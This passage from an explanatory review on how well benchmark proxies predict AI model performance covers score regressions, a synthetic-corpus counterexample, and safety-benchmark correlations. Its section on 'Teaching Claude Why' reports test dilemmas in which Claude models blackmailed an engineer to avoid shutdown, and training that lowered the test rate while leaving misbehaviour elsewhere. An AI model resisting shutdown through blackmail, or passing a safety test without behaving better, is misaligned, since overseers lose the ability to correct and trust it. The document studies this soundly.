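Leaving out one laboratory at a time gives a better estimate of how well the line would predict scores for a new laboratory's models. The average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Amin's line did better on five models released later, missing their science scores by 2.0 points on average. But guessing 87 for each, the average for earlier models with coding scores of at least 74, would have missed by only about 3. One of the five, GLM-5.1, also has the same coding and science scores as GLM-5, which Amin used to fit the line.

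The line is little help in judging which of today's similar models is better, because their scores fall in a narrow range. Among the 17 entries with coding scores of at least 74, the correlation is only 0.21. It rises to 0.48 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose science score was unusually low.

### A proxy that ranks two corpora the wrong way round

Some researchers hope that a general measure of how much structure a model has learned from its data can explain how well it will do on new tasks. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial collections of text for which such a measure gives the wrong answer. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means that the test data differs from the training data.)

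Every sequence had 64 symbols, most of which were background made of nested and repeated patterns. The last six contained a small puzzle about whether two symbols belonged to the same hidden group.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Rich and highly repetitive | Simpler and less regular |
| Sequences with a real puzzle | 10% | 95% |
| Noise in the puzzle | 8% | 1% |

In the remaining sequences, the answer was random. Li trained the same small model on each corpus, using 50,000 sequences and three random seeds. The proxy was essentially how well the model predicted held-out text from its own corpus. Li then froze the model and trained a probe on its activations to answer the puzzle. The final test kept the puzzle's rule but scrambled the background.

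| Seed | A's lead on the proxy | B's lead in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 |

The proxy ranked A higher every time, but B gave much better accuracy in two of the three seeds. With 5,000 test sequences, the gaps of 25 and 47 points can't be noise in the test, though the 0.6-point gap for the first seed could be.

Li ran two further comparisons to find the reason. When puzzles were equally common in both corpora, A's richer background still gave it a proxy lead of 1.27, but the accuracy gap almost vanished. This fits Li's explanation that background patterns improve the proxy score without helping with the puzzle. The other comparison fits it less well, because when only the puzzles differed, B's accuracy lead averaged just 1.6 points, compared with 24 in the main experiment. If more and cleaner puzzles were enough to produce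 B's advantage, most of it should have remained. Perhaps the model learns the puzzle's rule only when the background is simple enough, and even then only on some runs.

A single clear reversal refutes the claim that this proxy always ranks corpora correctly. But three runs of a tiny model on invented data can't show how often reversals happen. Even for this one pair of corpora, two reversals in three runs are compatible with a true reversal rate from 9% to 99%. Li presents the study as a counterexample and makes no claim about real corpora.

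Li's proxy also differs from those in the studies above because it compares how predictable each corpus is to a model trained on it, which automatically favors repetitive corpora. Patel and colleagues instead tested every model on the same expert solutions, drawn from tasks related to the target.

### When developers train on the proxy

Developers can also break the relation between a proxy and its target by trying to improve a model's score on the proxy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which the proxy was a set of fictional dilemmas and the target was good behaviour in general. In each dilemma, Claude could do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas.

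The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with well-behaved responses, which cut the rate to 15%. Using responses that also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation cut it to 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it.

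The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model had the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The different setting was not enough by itself, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

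Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways, but an evaluator who relied only on the blackmail test could have missed a large difference between them.

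### Correlations that depend on safety work

*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. In a blog post about the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) put the share of highly correlated benchmarks at around half. They advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that have low correlations with capabilities, since more capable models would probably solve the others anyway.

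A commenter objected that the correlation could arise because newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training. Coauthor adamk agreed that the correlations do not show an "intrinsic or causal connection". He said the paper doesn't claim they will persist in more capable models or after new safety techniques, and recommended calculating correlations within one class of models, such as those trained with the same methods.

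A forecast based on a correlation is safe to act on only if the action doesn't remove whatever produces the correlation. For example, if safety training produces the correlation between capability and good behaviour, and developers stop that training because the correlation is high, the next models could be more capable and behave worse.

### Matching the evidence to the use

A proxy should have passed a test on the same kind of change that its user expects to meet. The four common uses involve different changes:

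| Use | Evidence needed | Must the user know the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking similar models | The proxy ranked recent models of the same kind correctly | No |
| Forecasting a new kind of model | Small errors on whole families, laboratories and later models left out of the fitting | No, but it helps to predict which changes matter |
| Setting a safety threshold | The same, plus a margin for the largest errors and evidence that nobody trained on the proxy | Preferably, with direct tests of any model near the limit |
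| Choosing what to train | A training experiment with a control arm and a separate measure of the target | Yes, at least the effect of the training |

Ranking models is the easiest use of a proxy because some errors cancel. Ling and colleagues point out that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together. This hardly changes the order. Mistakes are also easy to catch, since a developer can use the proxy to choose the top few candidates and then test those directly.

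When a proxy is used to check a threshold, the same shared error could push every model past the limit at once. Prediction intervals also matter more. Suppose an evaluator had only coding scores and had to be nearly certain that a model would score below 90 on the science test. Amin's line reaches 90 at a coding score of 85. Allowing for the interval of 16.2 points, the evaluator could clear only models with coding scores below about 53. Of Amin's 34 entries, 25 score higher than that and would need to take the science test.

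A developer can't reliably tell whether a proxy is a good or bad training task from how well it ranks models. Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, studied systems that detect machine faults from sound. Within each type of training, a model's score on its training task did not reliably predict how well it detected faults, yet training models to classify sounds still produced some of the best fault detectors.
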